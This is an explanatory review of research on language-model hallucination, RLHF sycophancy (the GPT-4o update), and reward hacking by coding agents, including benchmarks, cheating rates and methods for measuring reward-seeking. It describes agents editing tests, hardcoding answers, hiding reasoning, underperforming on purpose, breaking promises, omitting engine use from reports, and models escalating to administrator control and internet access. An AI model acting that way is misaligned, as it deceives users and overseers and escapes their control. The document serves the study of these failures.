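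The spread suggests that builders have a good deal of control over how often their models guess. All these models learned to predict text and received the same instructions in the test, so the cross-entropy loss alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 4 and 57 percent. Rates have also changed sharply from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate 38 percentage points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The companies most likely changed how later training treats wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, but the scores don't show what they changed.

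A model may give a wrong answer because it has learned something false and has no internal sign of doubt, rather than because it is guessing. The rates also cover different questions for different models. Fable 5.2 failed on only 21 percent of the questions, and these are probably harder than the ones a weaker model misses. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its results are not directly comparable with those from the original test.

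Which model is better for facts depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A hypothetical cautious model that answers 40 questions in 100 correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4 percent would give two or three wrong answers, compared with Fable 5.2's twelve. It would also give 39 fewer right answers. Someone who checks every answer would do better with Fable 5.2, while someone who can't check any might prefer the cautious model.

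Artificial Analysis now takes guessing into account in its main ranking. Accuracy on this test counts for 10 percent of the total and one minus the hallucination rate for another 5 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but the combination can lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and declines the other 90. It earns 10.04 of the 15 available points. If it then answers ten of those 90 correctly, its accuracy rises from 79 to 80 percent. But its 120 errors are now divided by the 200 questions it didn't get right, instead of 210, so its hallucination rate rises from 57 to 60 percent and it earns only 10.00 points. A developer who trained for this ranking would have a slight incentive to teach such a model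 to withhold answers it knows, an incentive the net score does not create.

### What a text predictor can learn about the world

A system trained to predict text can learn more than which words go together, because predicting text well can require a model of whatever the text describes. If a document says to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, the most reliable way to predict the next number is to do the calculation.

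The same applies to telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. In the case of Australia's capital, half the examples might come from encyclopaedias, which always say Canberra, and half from forums, where only 40 percent do. A model that ignored the source could then achieve an average loss no lower than 0.61, while one that recognised the source could reach 0.34. Training to reduce the loss therefore encourages a model to learn which texts are reliable, and later training can make it answer more like an encyclopaedia.

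The blog post *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary* (neonvagabond.xyz) replies to philosophers who call such models' output "bullshit" because the models are designed without regard for truth. It argues that people mostly answer correctly when asked about a document in front of them, so a convincing imitation of their answers has to be mostly correct too. It also notes that builders now reward models directly for correct mathematics and working code, which changes what the models are optimised for.

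The post's claim that language models have no model of the world against which to assess truth seems too strong, however. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity, and its answers to questions about its own claims, help predict whether those claims are accurate. This information falls well short of a complete picture of the world, but a model would need information of this kind to decline to answer at the right moments.

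This reply works best for subjects with patterns to learn, such as arithmetic, grammar and much of science. It doesn't help with a stranger's birthday, which no one could work out from understanding the world. The bound on errors holds for any calibrated text predictor, however it works inside. For facts like birthdays, a better model can at most detect that it lacks the answer. Whether it then outputs "I don't know" depends on how its builders score that response.

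## Language models rewarded by raters and by tests

Later training mostly relies on people's ratings or automatic checks, but people sometimes approve of bad answers, and a program can pass its tests without doing its job.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Reward models learn from raters' choices between pairs of answers. Written out in full, the function σ in their loss gives the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another, a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

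P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters prefer A to B in 60 percent of comparisons, the scores that best fit their choices differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This difference depends only on how often raters chose A, so it is the same whether they found A more accurate or liked it because it agreed with them.

Suppose A is flattering and B is blunt but more accurate, and the language model starts out giving each of them half the time. Training then raises the average score minus β times the distance from the starting model. The mix of answers that maximises this target multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. The odds of a flattering answer become (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), which gives these shares:

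| β | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

With β at 1, the model flatters as often as raters preferred flattery. With β at 0.1, it flatters almost every time, although raters chose the blunt answer in 40 percent of comparisons. The reward model in this example fits the ratings perfectly. Errors in its scores would add the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Real training doesn't reach the exact maximum, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

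### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, discourage sycophancy, so the training had moved the model away from its stated purpose.

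OpenAI trains these models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

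An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it two points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, and both signals still score every answer as before, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher and training starts to favour it.

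OpenAI's standard tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who then tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

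The trial with users was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of feedback that training had just used as a reward. A model trained to get more thumbs-up will tend to get more of them in a trial, whether or not it has become more useful. The testers' impressions were better evidence in this respect because nobody had trained the model to please them.

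OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The company then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the metrics look good.

In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, because some bad advice becomes obvious with time. But it still measures satisfaction, and someone whose bad idea the model encouraged may stay satisfied for a long while.

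### Raters who cannot judge the answer

Raters who want the truth may still fail to recognise it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers concluded that training with an ordinary, imperfect reward had led a model to exploit people's weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when its answers were wrong. They then trained models with what they treated as a perfect reward, given only for correct answers to questions and for programs that passed every test.

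The models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The models were rewarded for correct answers but not for clear explanations, and their explanations were generally unconvincing. Evaluators often said they were unsure. A company that compared models by approval could therefore have rejected the more accurate one. But the evaluators' reaction was also reasonable, because a correct answer is less useful to someone who has no good reason to believe it.

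Reward models can also pick up preferences that nobody intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins constantly. OpenAI had made a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it scored responses higher when they mentioned such creatures. The trained models mentioned them more often, and OpenAI used some of their responses to train new models, which strengthened the habit. Flattery is harder to notice than goblins, which hardly anyone asks for, because many users like being flattered.

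Sycophancy persists in newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests of AI models, gave Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a sycophancy score of 17.0 percent in November 2026. One model's score does not show whether the problem has grown or shrunk since GPT-4o.

### How an agent passes tests without doing the task

The 2024 experiment treated passing every test as a perfect reward for a program. But coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, can pass every test without writing a correct program. Suppose a user asks for a function that detects prime numbers, and the tests try it on 7, 10 and 13. An agent can write a function that only looks up the right answers for those three numbers. If the agent can edit the tests, it can also change the expected answers.

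*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found subtler methods. Some agents returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeded. Others made a function count how many times it had run, so that it could give different answers to the same input.

These tricks are usually hard to distinguish from honest solutions because both pass the tests. Zhong and colleagues addressed this by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description. In the one-off version, they changed a single expected answer. In the conflicting version, they added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that a function might have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. They told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone. Agents could pass only by breaking these instructions, so the pass rate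 measured how often they cheated.

The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software projects. A language model wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that either the original fix or the unchanged software could pass.

OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54 percent of the conflicting ones, and only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. In part of the 76 percent, the model may have treated the tests as more reliable than the description, which programmers sometimes forget to update. That explanation doesn't apply to the conflicting tasks, where two tests contradict each other.

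Zhong and colleagues also changed the instructions and the agent's options. GPT-5's cheating rate fell as follows:

| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and call for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. They almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but made less difference in large software projects. Giving the agent an option to stop worked much better in those projects. It also cut cheating by OpenAI's o3 from 49 to 12 percent, though it did much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Without this option, an agent that admitted defeat had to keep submitting attempts and receiving reports of failed tests, so some of the cheating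 occurred because the agent had no honest way to end the task.

Other remedies had drawbacks. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided this loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that recognised particular tests. Letting agents try several times raised their average success on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised their cheating on conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 percent. Language models that monitored the agents caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench, where the code is more complicated.

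### Cheating on tasks that have an honest solution

ImpossibleBench measures what agents do when they cannot pass the tests honestly, so its rates are a poor guide to their behaviour in ordinary work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of which an agent could solve honestly. It put most of each problem's tests in a file that the agent could read and edit, and hid up to ten others. Language models then judged the solutions, and people reviewed the suspicious ones.

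In nine of the problems the tests were themselves faulty. Some contradicted the problem, and others accepted only one of several valid answers. The researchers reported these nine separately:

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote in test answers, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Wrote in test answers, 9 faulty problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
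| Used a partial shortcut, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

Agents rarely wrote in the answers when the problem was sound. The rates were higher for faulty problems, but they represent only four, three and two problems out of nine, so the exact percentages mean little. The increase still fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that agents cheat much more when an honest solution will not pass.

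Partial shortcuts are harder to classify. An agent might solve small inputs properly and return zero for all large ones, because zero is usually correct. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned but do not call it reward hacking, since it may be the agent's best effort at a problem it cannot solve. Whether the shortcut deceives anyone depends largely on whether the agent discloses that the solution is incomplete.

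Hidden tests did not reliably catch the shortcuts. Three of Claude's shortcuts passed both the visible and hidden tests, while some honest solutions failed a hidden test because of an unusual input. Some of Claude's attempts to write answers directly into the code covered so few tests that the program failed even the visible ones, so a researcher who examined only successful programs would have missed them. Language-model judges did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cases of cheating, though there were only a dozen.

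Even an edit to the test file does not prove that a model cheated. In a few runs, Gemini solved the problem correctly and then deleted the file. The researchers think Gemini had learned during training to tidy up its own test files, and did the same here.

Gabor and colleagues later added newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no significant change in cheating over time. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, but this may only be because the problems stayed the same and newer models could solve more of them honestly. A newer study, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), gives some support to this explanation. It tested 13 models on longer tasks where they could skip a verification step, infer answers from nearby data or tamper with the functions that scored them. According to Rogero, models that did not cheat on the standard versions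 sometimes did on harder ones.

### Longer routes to the answer

Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found a similar pattern, with Anthropic's models as the exception, and SpecBench found the reverse. These studies used different tasks and defined cheating differently, so there may be no general answer.

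The evidence that cheating has become more elaborate is stronger. In March 2026 Anthropic reported on a web-search test in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the encoded answers online. It succeeded twice and failed sixteen times. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some commands that agents used to reach the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried others.

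In June, Cursor used a language model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of software repairs. The model classified 63 percent of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This matters a great deal for anyone using the score to measure problem-solving, but it isn't necessarily bad behaviour, since a programmer who found a published fix for a bug would normally use it.

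Before the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's models had spent over two months exploiting an internal system for managing software. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only when the system crashed. The company removed the models' access, patched the weaknesses and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet.

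Rogero argues that OpenAI had been reinforcing this behaviour by training the models while their exploits were succeeding. Reinforcement learning does generally strengthen behaviour that succeeds, but we can't tell from the order of events how much the training contributed. Capable agents with a difficult task and a weak barrier might have broken through it anyway.

Cheating also occurs in everyday use. The research group Transluce examined transcripts of people working with coding agents and looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the monitoring of their work. It found high rates of both and rated nearly 2 percent of the cases as severe. A user who accepts an agent's exaggerated report may not learn about a fault until the software fails.

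### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

A model rewarded in training for a trick that works on one test may learn only that trick, or it may learn something broader. Anthropic had already studied in a controlled setting whether gaming a task's rules could develop into more worrying behaviour. In its 2025 study, models that learned to cheat in training also showed a large increase in other misconduct. According to Rogero's summary, they became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic research in August 2026 also found that cheating in training led to more serious misalignment.

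Anthropic then tried training the 2025 model with human ratings. The bad behaviour disappeared from casual conversation but persisted in more complex tasks. A reward model learns from the situations that raters see, so training on casual conversations may not change what an agent does when it edits a company's code. Someone who tested this model only by chatting to it would have missed the bad behaviour that remained.

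A technique called inoculation prompting worked better. During training, the builder tells the model that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still cheat to pass every test and earn a reward, but it is no longer disobeying the builder by doing so. Training then reinforces permitted cheating, which seems less likely to spread into deception or sabotage. The builder also learns where the tests are weak.

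This explanation is plausible, but researchers don't yet understand well why the technique works. Rogero notes that later work has found gaps in the technique, and that Anthropic recommends it as one defence among several. The technique also doesn't make the tests harder to cheat. If the model learns that cheating is fine when someone permits it, the builder still has to make sure the model can tell when nobody has given permission.

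Builders can also monitor the notes that many models write while reasoning. OpenAI's models have sometimes openly described cheating in these notes. In one training run, a model wrote that the tests only called the main program and checked its return value, planned to return success immediately, and added "Let's hack." The notes are useful as evidence partly because models have not been trained to make them look good. If builders penalise a model during training for notes that reveal cheating, it can learn to hide its reasoning and continue to cheat.

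Agents can learn to cheat from each other without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents that shared a record of their work. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

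Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Having seen an accepted cheat also affected how agents behaved on new problems with an empty record, where 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work.

This may be partly because language models predict text, and a cheat in the record makes another cheat a more likely continuation. Labelling the cheat "rejected" adds one word but leaves the working trick in the record. If this explanation is right, removing the cheat should help more than marking it as wrong.

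### Rates in December 2026

Gray Swan launched its tracker at the start of December 2026. The reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. The figures below for OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's own page, and Faisal reports the others:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
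| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These averages are quite uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its rank relative to GPT-6.2 Sol is unclear. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for this uncertainty to explain. Google's models also vary widely, and Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't lead to any particular rate of cheating.

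Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its definition of cheating covers more than fooling a test. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent met its goal in a way that harmed the people it was working for, but this may have been carelessness about the file's owner rather than deliberate deception of a grader.

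For the same reason, a cheating rate doesn't measure reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for it separately by changing what a model believes about its grader. A model that can recognise a test may also behave better during the test than elsewhere.

### When the instructions are unclear

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8 percent is surprising because an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, appeared to cheat every time in a chess experiment. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a published test in which the agent played one game against a strong chess program. The instructions said that the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. The agent also had access to Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. It used Stockfish in all 20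 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one, and did not mention doing so in any of its final reports.

Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a short definition. The definition described doing a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, and did not mention engines or tools. In each of five games, the agent read the definition at the start, never used the engine, and lost. A very small change also worked: when "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability", with no separate definition, the agent used the engine in one game out of ten.

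Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count the available tools as part of its ability. If so, the agent in the original experiment failed to infer an unstated rule rather than knowingly breaking one. The same doubt applies to other results. An agent in Vaid's experiments, for example, might reasonably take a promise to accept any work that passes the visible tests as permission to pass them by any means.

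The change from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is far too large to be luck, so the wording mattered. But the definition made the rule both clearer and more prominent, so the result fits two explanations. The agent may have misunderstood the original instructions, or it may have guessed what the tester wanted and given that less weight than winning. Its failure to mention the engine is some, though not strong, evidence for the second explanation, since agents leave many harmless details out of their reports.

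Under OpenAI's test for Codex, the chess agent would count as misaligned only if it could tell what the tester wanted. Someone could check this by describing the game to the same model in a separate conversation, where it has nothing to win, and asking whether using Stockfish would be legitimate.

A small pilot suggests that the agent may have been able to tell that using the chess engine was dishonest. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* describes giving ten agents a 95-word agreement about honesty and integrity that did not mention chess engines. None of them used the engine, and all of them lost. Three of the ten agents without the agreement used the engine. If those three had been assigned to the two groups at random, all of them would have ended up in the group without the agreement about one time in ten, so the result needs repeating with more games.

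Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, objected on more practical grounds that Hoang could try 41 versions of the instructions and see which ones worked, while someone who gives an agent a real task has to choose the wording beforehand and can't list everything the agent shouldn't do. An agent that behaves well only under carefully chosen wording is therefore risky to use, even if all its mistakes come from misunderstanding the instructions.

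Clear instructions have not always stopped models from cheating. Rogero reproduces results from METR's 2025 tests, in which a model cheated 80 percent of the time under the original instructions. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and asking it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95 percent.

A larger and more recent study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), found that instructions do help. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the system that ran the test.

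Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent of runs under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Some of this drop probably came from clearer rules, which supports Hoang's point, but a threat of failure can also deter an agent that already understood the rules.

Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under those instructions, and four cheated more often than before. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Even the milder warning had told the models to solve the challenge legitimately, and it is hard to read that as permission to look for the answer in the grading system. This holds even though any list of forbidden acts leaves gaps, and an agent might claim that its method was not on the list.

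## How to find out what a trained model pursues

A cheating rate measures how often an agent cheats, but not why. An agent that passes its tests without cheating may be trying to give the user a working program, or it may expect a reviewer to catch any trick. We can't tell which from the training target, because training only selects for behaviour that scores well, and the same behaviour can serve different goals.

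### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained system pursues reward. In reinforcement learning, a reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations running just before each press are mostly for tasks such as spotting and grabbing rubbish, so the reward strengthens those. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training has never strengthened a plan to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no particular reason for it to seize the button.

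Turner disagrees with the usual reply that training must produce systems that want reward because it selects systems that get a lot of it. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced people who care mostly about passing on their genes, but people mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it, like reaching red things in Hubinger's maze.

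These arguments show that training need not produce a system that pursues reward, but not that such systems will be rare. Turner has given up one argument that they would be. He had reasoned that an agent early in training has no concept of reward, so there would be no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner now accepts that reinforcement learning could strengthen such thoughts, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't make reward a model's top priority.

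On Turner's definition, a system optimises reward if it reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one of them. An agent that writes test answers into a program hasn't faced that choice, because it may treat passing the tests as the task. The cheating that researchers find in coding agents therefore neither refutes Turner nor shows that he is right.

### The agent that ran right

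In 2022 Lauro Langosco and co-authors trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to jump over obstacles to get there. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end, often passing the coin.

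OpenAI's boat went in circles because its reward was a poor proxy for racing. Nothing was wrong with the reward for the coin, which was exactly what the researchers wanted the agent to collect. But on every training level, several different goals led to the same moves and so to the same reward. Here are three of them, with two changes to the level that would help to separate them:

| Possible goal | Training levels | Coin moved to the middle | Whole level mirrored |
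|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs right | Stops at the coin | Runs left |
| Go right | Runs right | Passes the coin | Stays at the right |
| Reach the end wall | Runs right | Passes the coin | Runs left |

Any score that depends only on behaviour in the training levels is the same for all three goals (getting the coin, going right and reaching the end wall), so it can't determine which one the agent acquires. That depends on something else, such as which goal is easiest to learn, and running right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin. Moving the coin shows that the agent was not pursuing it, but not whether the agent was trying to go right or to reach the end wall. An experiment like this can only distinguish between goals that somebody has thought of.

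A fairly obvious remedy for the coin problem is to vary the coin's position during training. Varying the training tasks may not work for a model that has learned to please its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. If such a model predicts its grader correctly, it scores well on every training task, however varied the tasks are.

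Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking. A model can hack its reward out of habit, for example by skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader at all. A reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour earns a high score.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Models sometimes refer openly to graders in their written reasoning. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray-looking block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and returned 4. This is close to the choice Turner described, although the researchers picked the example by hand.

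On tests designed to draw out reward-seeking, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved partway through training) reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Some of those actions must have come without any written reasoning about a grader, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed them.

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence than signs of awareness alone, because it shows that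 the representation affected what the model did. It doesn't show whether the model sought the grader's approval or used its knowledge of the grader for something else.

A model's reasoning can be hard to interpret even when there is plenty of it. In March 2026 OpenAI described how o3 reasoned increasingly about rewards and oversight during the capabilities-focused part of its reinforcement learning. In one test, the share of runs that mentioned oversight kept rising while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain the change. The model also increasingly used words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking its work, which the researchers noticed only after a lot of manual reading.

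One of OpenAI's tests pressures the model to falsify a log of measurements that exceed a limit. Between the end of capabilities training and the released version of o3, reasoning about oversight in this test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of runs, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have learned to be honest, or it may partly have learned not to write such reasoning down, and OpenAI could not yet tell which. In another test, where the model learns that a high score will lead to restrictions on its abilities, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent, so the later training did not fix the problem everywhere.

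### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, wanted a measure that did not depend on what a model writes about itself. If a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, changing those beliefs should change the behaviour. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose two ways of doing something where neither is better. In the Python programming language, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an ordinary loop.
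2. Generate thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, internal memos and textbooks. In one set, the grader gives higher scores to comprehensions while users prefer loops. In the other set, the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set, using ordinary next-token prediction, until it has absorbed the beliefs.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and count how often each one uses comprehensions.
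5. Subtract one rate from the other:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the grader prefers loops

A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 points, and one that always followed users would have a gap of −100. If neither preference had any influence, the gap would be about zero.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have taken far fewer resources, but models tend not to take such statements at face value. When the researchers tried it with GPT-5.5, the model treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, because a model might imitate the description, and its behaviour would then not show whom it was trying to please.

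Step 2 gives users the opposite preference because an earlier version of the method, which used one preference at a time, didn't work. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which a fictional European law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aims only to help users might infer that they share the grader's preference. Giving users and the grader opposite preferences rules out that inference.

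To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. The grader version, for example, had a gap of 81 points against users. On three other sets of tasks, the method mostly worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the user version leaned slightly towards the grader.

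The researchers mainly blame the user version's training, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but a method biased towards graders would give the same result. The user version did move towards users compared with the original, so the method seems more trustworthy for comparing two versions of a model than for determining whom a single model obeys.

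### Broken promises during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. OpenAI had not yet given these checkpoints any safety training, so the results describe o3 during development rather than the model the public used.

They started with coding style, including the choice between comprehensions and loops. Across 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets and patchy on the other two. Gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law changed much less, which suggests that o3 had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

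Nobody is harmed by a for-loop, so the researchers next tried the method on honesty. In this task an agent needs a file-editing tool to finish some code, but it first has to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one rewarding finished tasks at any cost and the other insisting on honesty. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, in about 300 runs per figure:

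| Belief from the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

For their coding-style results, the researchers mostly compare odds instead of percentages, because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. Doing the same with the promises gives:

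early checkpoint: (0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.24/0.76) ≈ 2

late checkpoint: (0.87/0.13) ÷ (0.09/0.91) ≈ 68

Swapping the beliefs doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 later. In both conditions, the late checkpoint mostly did the opposite of what it believed the leadership wanted, so it was not just following its developer. In one run, it recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests and that the tests would fail, then made the promise and broke it.

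The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at about the same rate before it had read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise in nine runs out of ten. A model that is honest for this reason might stop being honest once it believes that nobody is grading it. In the task with the falsified log, the late checkpoint's behaviour also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early checkpoint's did.

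The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, up from 33 in the original model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to cheat had apparently given the model a broader tendency to side with graders. In the other, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood already had the impression that this model had internalised the training less. The documents were also about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little effect on a model from another company.

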